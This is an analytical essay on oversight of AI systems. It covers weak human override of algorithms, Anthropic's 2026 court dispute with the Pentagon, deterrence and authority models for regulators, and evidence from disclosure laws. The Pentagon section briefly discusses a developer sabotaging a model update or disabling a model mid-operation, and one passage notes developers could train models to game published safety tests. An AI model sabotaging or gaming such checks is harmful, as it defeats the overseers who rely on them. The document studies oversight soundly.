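Many laws and company policies rely on a person who can override an algorithm's individual decisions. A benefits officer, for example, might review 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. She may reject any of them, but she sees only a score and must write a justification whenever she disagrees. Her manager treats rejections as delays. She has the legal power and the technical means to override, but not the time, information or backing to use them. Manheim and Homewood describe a person in this position as a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process.

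The officer may also take the blame. Grote and colleagues warn that people who control a system can pass accountability to people who do not. The agency that bought the algorithm and set her quota could point out that she had approved every decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies, the technology scholar Ben Green argued more broadly that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance, which helps governments adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. In effect, he would rely less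 on overriding single outputs and more on approval before use.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what was presented as an AI system. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them were free to reject the suggestions, so permission to override a system is not enough to ensure that even specialists correct its errors. The experiment does not show how many such mistakes reach patients, because the researchers chose how often the system erred.

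People did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a field study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova. Staff at an American child-welfare hotline used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. One plausible reason is that they had heard the call and could consult other records, whereas the radiologists were judging the same image as the supposed AI. Green's objection is therefore strongest where overseers have no information beyond what the algorithm uses.

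### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer and its customer can each control part of the same AI system. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over how such control was divided. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's requests, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The department and the cloud companies tested each new version before deploying it.

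In the autumn of 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Exclusion would be a customer's veto extended to other buyers, and compulsion would be a power to direct. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Its formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March, and the department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

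The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces may do. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". One official said Anthropic had suggested in a December meeting that the department would have to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer may not have time to make that call mid-operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

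Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On this view, Anthropic could refuse two uses of its own model but had no veto over any operation, because the department could buy another company's model.

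Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. It also held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, although the department could still choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

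Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion upheld in September stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

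The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that argument and relied on the risk that the company would supply a sabotaged update. Testing each version reduces this risk but cannot rule it out, and at the hearing in May one appeals judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in the California case that the same is true of every other developer's models. Anthropic also had a verification problem, because it could forbid two uses of Claude but could not see whether the department was complying.

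## Why each right is weak without the other

Anthropic had some control over how the Pentagon used Claude but no right to inspect that use, and METR could inspect Anthropic but not control it. Economic theories of punishment, authority and the value of information apply to both cases, and simple arithmetic based on each theory shows how much the missing right matters. Most of the figures in the examples are hypothetical.

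### Deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. He uses a single probability, that of conviction. For AI companies it helps to split this in two, because an inspector may find a violation and nobody may act on it. A company's expected cost of a violation is then

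p × q × F,

where p is the chance that someone detects the violation, q is the chance that an authority acts once someone has detected it, and F is the loss that the action imposes on the company. F can include the cost of obeying an order as well as a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which analyses audits of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model, counts both the fine and the performance the model loses when the company has to remove the data properly.

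A company that cares only about its average profit complies if complying costs less than p × q × F. Suppose the law requires a safety test that costs a developer €1 million. Inspectors detect a fifth of skipped tests (p = 0.2), the authority acts on a tenth of those (q = 0.1), and the developer then loses €10 million (F). The expected cost of skipping the test is only €0.2 million, so the developer skips it. Doubling p raises the expected cost to €0.4 million, which is still less than the test costs. Leaving p at 0.2 and raising q to 0.8 raises the expected cost to €1.6 million, so the developer runs the test. If q stayed at 0.1, catching every skipped test would raise the expected cost only to €1 million, which is exactly what the developer saves by skipping the test.

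The opposite happens when p is near zero. If inspectors detect one skipped test in a hundred and the authority acts on 80 per cent of those they detect, the expected cost is €0.08 million. Acting every time would raise it only to €0.1 million. Of the two changes, only more inspection would work here, since detecting a fifth of the violations would again bring the expected cost to €1.6 million.

New York City has had trouble catching violations of its AI hiring law, which requires employers that use AI to screen job candidates to publish a yearly independent audit for bias. The city agency that enforces the law reviewed 32 of these audits and found one problem, whereas state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to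 the city's hotline never reached the agency. Employers that publish nothing are even harder to catch, because companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year. If the agency caught one violation in 17 and imposed the maximum fine each time, the expected fine for a year-long violation would be about $32,000. The agency has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

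European data protection authorities may have more trouble with q. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from official statistics that 1.3 per cent of the cases before them between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This is not an estimate of q, because a case may begin with a complaint that reveals no breach, and an authority can act without imposing a fine. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 per cent within four years without a significant rise in fines, so more money does not seem enough to raise q.

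Some analyses do not separate the chance that a violation is detected from the chance that it is then punished. In an example based on India's data protection law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a violation risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15 per cent chance of incurring both, the expected cost of a violation is 525 million rupees, and the company would comply at any chance above about 3 per cent. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters, rather than the size of the fine. But the example uses a single probability for both detection and punishment, so it cannot show whether the regulator needs more inspectors or more willingness to act.

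A legislature short of inspectors might raise F instead, but many developers could not pay a fine large enough to make up for rare detection. If only the product of the three numbers matters, a few enormous fines deter as well as many small ones and cost less to enforce. Becker argues that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government should let the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and make the punishment extremely severe. The usual formula, which FindLaw gives, sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a harm of €10 million that inspectors detect 1 per cent of the time would require a fine of €1 billion. A company has no reason to fear the part of a fine that exceeds everything it owns. Becker also cites early estimates for seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction generally had more effect than the severity of the punishment.

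Heavier fines also change how offenders and enforcers behave. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) show that companies in a price-fixing cartel may respond by spending more on concealment, which lowers p. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) treats enforcement as a game between criminals and the police. In this model, higher penalties make crime less attractive, so the police have less reason to patrol, and crime returns to its old level. Tsebelis would instead change what the police gain from enforcing the law. *Does Punishment Matter* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilds the game using empirical findings and concludes that harsher penalties may reduce offending. The dispute is about what motivates enforcers, and an AI regulator that fears a long court case against a rich company may well have weak motives to act.

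The deterrence formula treats p as something a regulator can simply raise, but more visits do not necessarily catch more of the serious offenders. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that doubling inspections of Indian factories increased compliance only slightly. The formula also predicts more law-breaking than regulators observe. Many companies comply even though audits are rare and penalties low, as Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note. One explanation is that a company caught once moves into a group that faces different odds of inspection and different fines, so a first violation has consequences beyond the first fine. In their laboratory experiment, however, participants responded less sharply to this arrangement than the theory predicted. Habit and a sense of duty may explain some of the remaining compliance.

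Finally, a fine leaves the choice with the company, and the formula assumes that the company chooses rationally. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) acknowledges both limits in its own incentive scheme for AI developers. A developer that underestimates the danger may go ahead however large the fine is. The regulator then needs the right to make the decision itself, and the value of that right depends on how much the regulator knows.

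### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's managers, who have to choose one of several projects or none. The projects look identical to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and at least one would be very bad for each party, so a party that hasn't investigated would rather choose none than pick at random. The principal and the agent prefer different projects, and each can work to find out which is which.

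In the AI case, the regulator can be the principal and the developer the agent. The projects can be releasing a model to everyone, releasing it only to verified customers, or retraining it before release. Each party may or may not learn what these options involve. If the regulator knows, it picks its favourite. If only the developer knows, it proposes its favourite, and the regulator approves because it might choose something worse on its own. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The developer then has real authority, although the regulator keeps formal authority.

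The regulator's own choice therefore prevails with probability E, and the developer's with probability (1 − E) × e. If the regulator has a 0.1 chance of knowing the options and the developer 0.9, the regulator's choice prevails 10 per cent of the time and the developer's 81 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent neither knows enough, so nothing is released. If better inspection raises the regulator's chance to 0.6, its choice prevails 60 per cent of the time and the developer's 36 per cent.

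The same calculation applies to an inspector who has no right to decide. The developer picks its favourite when it knows the options, and otherwise follows the inspector's advice. The developer's chance of knowing the options is 0.9 throughout the table.

| Who has the final say | Regulator's chance of knowing | Regulator's choice prevails | Developer's choice prevails | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
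| Regulator | 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Regulator | 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Developer | 0.1 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Developer | 0.6 | 6% | 90% | 4% |

The regulator gets its way 10 per cent of the time when it has the final say but little knowledge, 6 per cent when it has good knowledge but no final say, and 60 per cent when it has both.

Rubber-stamping makes sense only if the developer's preferred option is on average better for the regulator than no release. A regulator that fears a catastrophe may think it is worse, and can then refuse approval. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the projects would harm the principal, who can withhold approval until the agent provides evidence that rules out that project. The power to approve can therefore substitute for some inspection, but only if the regulator can verify the evidence, and it may need its own access to do that.

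Closer monitoring also gives the developer less reason to investigate, because the regulator more often makes its own choice instead of following the developer's proposal. Suppose the developer's effort falls by as much as the regulator's chance of knowing enough rises, so that e = 1 − E. The first case, with 0.1 and 0.9, fits this formula. When the regulator's chance rises to 0.6, the developer's falls to 0.4. The developer's choice then prevails only 16 per cent of the time, and the chance that neither knows enough rises from 9 to 24 per cent.

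Whether the regulator still gains depends on how similar the two parties' interests are. Let the regulator's favourite be worth 100 to it, and the developer's favourite 100 × α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the cost of inspection, the regulator's expected benefit is

100 × [E + (1 − E) × e × α].

If α is 0.5, closer inspection by the regulator raises the benefit from 50.5 to 68, although it would have reached 78 if the developer had kept up its effort. If α is 0.8, closer inspection lowers the benefit from 74.8 to 72.8, because without it the developer would have found a plan that suited the regulator nearly as well.

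The argument applies only to some kinds of inspection. Aghion and Tirole contrast their theory with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether a developer ran a required test is a similar case, so the worry about initiative does not arise. That worry applies when nobody yet knows the right safeguard and the developer is most likely to discover it, which is common with new AI models.

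Experiments support the general pattern. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) had participants play a version of the game for money. The game's main predictions about how behaviour changes held, but between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates made no effort, even though a small effort cost very little and almost always paid. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Giving officers more autonomy from their monitors cut the prices they paid by 9 per cent without lowering quality, and the effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals. But these officers were buying goods for the government, whereas a developer that gains autonomy may put the extra effort into a faster release instead of a safer one.

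Giving the regulator formal authority can also make the developer more secretive. The developer gains from volunteering a document that would make the regulator's investigation easier only if the regulator's preferred option would give the developer a larger share of its best possible payoff than e, the developer's own chance of knowing the options. If e is 0.9, that share must exceed 90 per cent. In the basic theory, a developer that keeps the final say always gains from a better-informed adviser, because the adviser cannot overrule it. A regulator that gains the power to stop releases may therefore learn less from voluntary cooperation than METR does, so it needs a legal right to demand records.

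Lack of time has a similar effect to lack of access. Aghion and Tirole show that principals investigate less when a decision is urgent or when they supervise many agents. In the hospital case, a regulator that heard about the translation trick on the Thursday would have had only a weekend to decide whether the company's promised fix was good enough.

The theory was made for organisations and doesn't fit regulation exactly. For example, a court may overturn a regulator's decision, and regulators usually know part of the truth rather than all or none of it. The theory also barely covers cases where a regulator discovers a danger after the model is on sale, when stopping it has become expensive.

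### The decision to stop

Let r be the probability that a model on sale is dangerous, H the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and S the cost of stopping. An authority that wants to minimise the expected loss should stop the model when

r × H > S.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (r = 0.1), would cause €100 million of harm if it is (H), and would cost €20 million to stop (S). The expected harm is €10 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the authority should let the model run. Now suppose a perfect inspection can reveal whether the model is dangerous. The authority then stops it only if it is, and the expected loss falls from €10 million to €2 million.

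| Rights the authority holds | What it does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | €10 million |
| Inspection only | Learns the truth but cannot stop the model | €10 million |
| Control only | Lets the model run, because a stop costs more than the expected harm | €10 million |
| Both | Stops the model only if it is dangerous | €2 million |

In this example each right is worthless alone, and together they are worth €8 million. That is also the most the authority should pay for the inspection if it already has the power to stop. *The Value of Information in War* traces this way of pricing information to Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, in 1966. The value of information is how much it improves the expected result of a decision, compared with deciding without it. A Stanford lecture, *Value-of-Information*, concludes that information has no value if it will not change the decision.

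Real tests make mistakes. A test might raise an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. After an alarm, the probability of danger rises from 10 to 47 per cent and the expected harm to €47 million, so the authority should stop the model. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. With the test, the expected loss is €5.4 million, of which €3.4 million comes from stops and €2 million from dangerous models that the test misses, so the test is worth €4.6 million. If the test instead raised an alarm for half of all safe models, an alarm would mean only a 15 per cent chance of danger, so the authority would be right to ignore it and the test would be worth nothing.

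Control can be valuable without inspection. If r were 0.3, the expected harm would be €30 million, and the authority should stop the model without inspecting it, which would save €10 million. A perfect inspection would then reduce the expected loss from €20 million to €6 million by letting safe models stay on sale. Developers of safe models would benefit from inspection, because without it the authority would stop their models too.

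A power to suspend can be useful even when r is low, because it allows time for an inspection. If a short suspension costs €3 million and prevents any harm while a perfect test runs, the expected loss is €5 million, half the loss from letting the model run.

These sums count everyone's losses equally, but the developer bears much of S while the public may bear most of H. A developer making the decision would therefore tend to stop too late, and an authority that heard only from victims might stop too early. For a new kind of danger, r and H may be little more than guesses. The calculation also ignores delay. If half the harm has already happened when the inspectors report, a stop prevents only €50 million, and a perfect inspection is worth €3 million instead of €8 million. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* also points out that acquiring information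 publicly can alter the decision-maker's earlier judgements, and so the information's value. For instance, a developer that knows a test is coming may repair the model first, which makes danger less likely before the test has begun.

### Information that moves third parties

Inspection can be useful without control, because others may act on what the inspector finds. Customers may leave after reading the report, and pressure from investors or the public may persuade a developer to withdraw a model even when no authority can force it to. The developer may also fix a fault it had not known about.

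The deterrence formula can take this into account. Let L be the loss a company suffers from other people's reactions when an inspector publishes a violation, whether or not an authority acts. The expected cost becomes

p × (q × F + L).

In the original example (p = 0.2, q = 0.1, F = €10 million), an L of €5 million raises the expected cost from €0.2 million to €1.2 million. The developer now runs the €1 million test, although the authority is as passive as before, and any L above €4 million is enough for this. Likewise, if there were an even chance that the developer would voluntarily withdraw a dangerous model after a published warning, perfect inspection without any power to stop the model would be worth €4 million.

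This is a serious objection, and it means the zero in the inspection-only case assumes something about other people's behaviour. But L depends on what readers learn and whether they can act on it. Redactions may remove the finding that would have alarmed them, and a hospital with no substitute for a model may keep using it. Readers may also react more strongly to an embarrassing fault than to a dangerous one.

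A good test of the objection would need inspectors with no power to give orders. They could examine many similar AI systems, report every fault privately to its developer, then publish a random half of the findings and delay the rest. Testers who did not know which findings were public would later check the repairs with new requests, so that a developer could not pass by blocking only the wording in the report. If developers repaired the published faults sooner or more often than the unpublished ones, publication would have had an effect beyond informing developers of the faults.

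Researchers would still have to rule out that companies made the repairs out of fear of regulators, who read the same reports. They could compare countries where an authority can act on such findings with countries where none can, and check whether companies lost customers or received complaints from investors before the repairs. A company's announcement soon after a critical report, such as Anthropic's in November, is much weaker evidence.

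## What published information changes when its readers cannot give orders

The United States has required food companies to label ingredients since 1906 and public companies to publish accounts since the 1930s. Readers can react to this information, but they cannot order the companies to do anything. Most readers of an AI developer's safety report are in the same position, and older disclosure laws show what their reactions can achieve.

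### From publication to changed conduct

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how a disclosure law can work. A company publishes something it would rather have kept quiet. Readers notice it, understand it and change what they do, perhaps by buying from a competitor. The company then notices their reaction and decides that behaving better is the best response. If any of these steps fails, the company carries on as before.

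American employers must post data sheets on dangerous chemicals, but workers understand only about 60 per cent of the information in them. A worker who does understand it may have no other job to go to. Another law entitles workers to 60 days' notice before a large plant closes. Workers can easily understand this notice, but Fung and colleagues found few documented cases in which an employer changed its mind after giving it. The workers had few alternatives, and the employer no longer needed them.

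Publication can also improve a reported figure without improving what the figure is meant to measure. When American factories had to report how many pounds of certain toxic chemicals they released, the reported total fell steeply. But some factories had only changed how they estimated their releases, and others may have switched to more toxic chemicals that they did not have to report. A developer that has to publish a test score could likewise train its model to do well on that test without making the model any safer.

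Fung and colleagues compared eight American disclosure systems and rated three highly effective (company accounts, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage lending data), three moderately effective and two ineffective. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil later analysed eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers.

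Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) are much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They found several hundred disclosure laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, reviewed research on how well such laws work, and concluded that the laws regularly fail. One reason is that each new disclosure competes with all the others. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of a mortgage form that a federal agency carefully simplified. The form did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower signing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, and no single agency has the authority to reduce that number.

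A critic in The Regulatory Review replied that the two scholars overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. The scholars' argument is strongest for the cases they mainly discuss, where an inexperienced person receives a standard form before making a difficult choice. It would apply to a notice telling patients that their hospital uses AI, but it applies less well to a developer's safety report, whose readers include journalists, investors and rival researchers. Ben-Shahar doubts that such intermediaries need disclosure laws to do their work, but Fung and colleagues point out that private parties cannot compel a company to reveal what it keeps secret.

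### Investors

Investors have money at stake, and many of them read company reports for a living. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules for exchange-listed companies to larger companies whose shares traded through dealers, or "over the counter". *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the companies that the law affected most with similar companies that already had to publish. Between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect, shares in the affected companies returned between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than the comparison predicted. The economists concluded that disclosure makes managers focus more on shareholders' interests, although they could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

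Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, doubt that investors valued the law. If investors had valued it, a company that moved its shares from dealers to the New York Stock Exchange should have gained more before 1964, when moving brought new disclosure duties, than afterwards. Battalio and colleagues found no statistical difference. They also found that most of the companies in earlier studies already gave investors financial information before the law required it. Share prices are also only indirect evidence of what managers do.

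A study of American mines measured conduct directly. In 2010, after 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to include their safety violations in those reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner also had to file a separate notice within four business days. All of this information was already public, because the mine-safety regulator had been publishing violations on its website since 2000, typically within 24 hours of an inspection.

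*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 affected owners with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. In the affected owners' mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. But productivity in the affected coal mines also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

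Inspectors could fine or close mines in both groups. In the deterrence formula, p, q and F were much the same for both, and the new law raised L, the loss from other people's reactions. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent after an owner filed a danger notice. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds' ownership fell more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the regulator's website. That website ranked 54,506th in the country for traffic, whereas fund managers routinely read SEC filings. A finding about an AI model may therefore have more effect in a developer's filings than on an evaluator's website, at least if the developer has public shareholders.

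### Workers and their unions

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects most other American workplaces, relies on local news. It sends out a press release when a fine exceeds $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace fined just above the cutoff probably differs little from one fined just below it, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violation.

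*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of a study by Johnson, reports that after a press release about one workplace, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations. By comparison, an ordinary inspection leads to 48 per cent fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Because a press release reaches many employers at once, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

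These employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. OSHA can fine employers everywhere, so fear of being fined next does not easily explain this pattern. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who had a stronger case for demanding changes after the bad publicity. This is not conclusive, because areas with strong unions may differ in other ways. The releases also announced fines, so the study measures what publicity adds to enforcement, not what publicity could do alone.

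### Restaurant customers

For years, the best-known success of disclosure was in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 introduced letter grades for hygiene that restaurants display in their windows. Customers can see the grade at a glance and eat elsewhere if they don't like it. In a 2003 study, Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose by 5.3 per cent where display was compulsory. Revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

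Fung and colleagues relied on this study when they rated the grades highly effective, and it influenced policy far beyond Los Angeles. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the study's result on illness in 61 per cent of the debates it identified about introducing grades.

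Ho and colleagues also showed that the result is unreliable. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Data going back to 1983 showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before that period, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994 as the outbreak subsided. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

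Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reported that adding two earlier years of data to Jin and Leslie's new analysis removed the effect.

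Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue, so customers may well have reacted as Jin and Leslie described. But a better score does not necessarily mean less illness, because restaurants can improve whatever earns points, and inspectors who know that a C costs a restaurant money may mark more generously.

### Shareholders in court

A shareholder who suspects serious misconduct can sell their shares, but can also ask to inspect the company's books and records. Delaware's corporate law, which governs most large American companies, allows such inspections for a proper purpose. If the purpose is to investigate wrongdoing, the shareholder must show a credible basis for suspecting it.

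A shareholder who sues directors on the company's behalf usually has to state specific facts about what the directors did before the court will let the case proceed, and inspection gives access to the company files that contain those facts. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. A shareholder used the inspection right to obtain board records and found no sign that the directors regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead on that basis.

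Shareholders of Boeing used the same right to inspect company records after the two crashes of the 737 Max. They never gained the power to ground an aircraft, but what they found in the records helped to persuade a court, which did have power over the directors, to hear their case. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

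Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally obtain only a fixed list of formal records, such as board minutes, material that the board received and annual accounts. They must also describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. A court can order a company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and provides clear and convincing evidence. Before the change, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were not enough.

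The Blue Bell shareholder might have succeeded even under the new rules, because the evidence was a gap in the board's minutes. A case that depends on what engineers wrote to one another would be harder. The same rules apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both Delaware corporations. Shareholders who suspected that directors had ignored warnings about a model could ask for the board's papers, but they would probably not get the warnings unless these had reached the board.

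### Naming AI companies

An early test of public naming in AI concerned face-analysis products that are now obsolete. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii to classify photographs of 1,270 members of parliament as male or female. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying about 21 to 35 per cent of them. The researchers named the companies when they published the results.

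Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

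This is encouraging but weaker than the evidence from mines. The first test did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The three companies might not have known about the fault before, and might have repaired it if they had been told privately. The repeat used the same photographs, so it doesn't show how much the products had improved on other faces.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, publicly scores named AI developers out of 100 on whether they disclose information such as the sources of their training data and the uses of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because developers gave the researchers previously unpublished information. It fell to 40 in the third edition, in December 2025. That edition used tougher questions and added new companies,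 so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the leading developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Customers probably choose a model for its abilities and price, and a developer that loses no sales over its score can accept a 40. California has since required the largest developers to disclose some information.

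### New York City's hiring law

New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is meant to inform job applicants about the software that screens them. The main figure in the bias audits that employers must publish is the impact ratio,

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most often selected group.

If the software puts forward 30 per cent of male applicants and 21 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.7 has complied with it and may keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

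Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required information. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. An outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, decided that it does not cover them, or did not use such software. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, since a published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

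The state comptroller's auditors found many more problems in the published audits than the city agency had. They also reported that the agency had received only two complaints in about two years. A law like this one is likely to produce few complaints. A rejected applicant may not know that software did the first screening, and cannot easily find out whether the employer should have published an audit. The employer must explain how to request an alternative to the software but does not have to offer one. Applicants who need work are also unlikely to avoid an employer because of a number on its website.

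### When publication worked

The table compares what readers in these cases could do with what happened.

| Published information | Main readers | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine violations in SEC filings | Investors | Sell shares | 13% fewer injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Workers at nearby employers | Press for changes through a union | 73% fewer violations nearby, but no improvement where unions were weak |
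| Restaurant grades | Customers | Eat elsewhere | Higher hygiene scores, no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Errors in face analysis | Customers and the press | Buy elsewhere, criticise | Far fewer errors, cause uncertain |
| Transparency Index | Customers, researchers and officials | Criticise, choose another model | Average score up, then down |
| Audits of hiring software | Job applicants | Very little | 18 audits found at 391 employers |

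Publication had the clearest effects where readers came across the information in their ordinary business, could tell which company it concerned, and could harm that company. It also helped that someone other than the company had collected the facts. Government inspectors recorded the violations in mines and workplaces, and outside researchers measured the errors in face analysis. Hiring audits are also independent, but the employer decides whether the law requires one.

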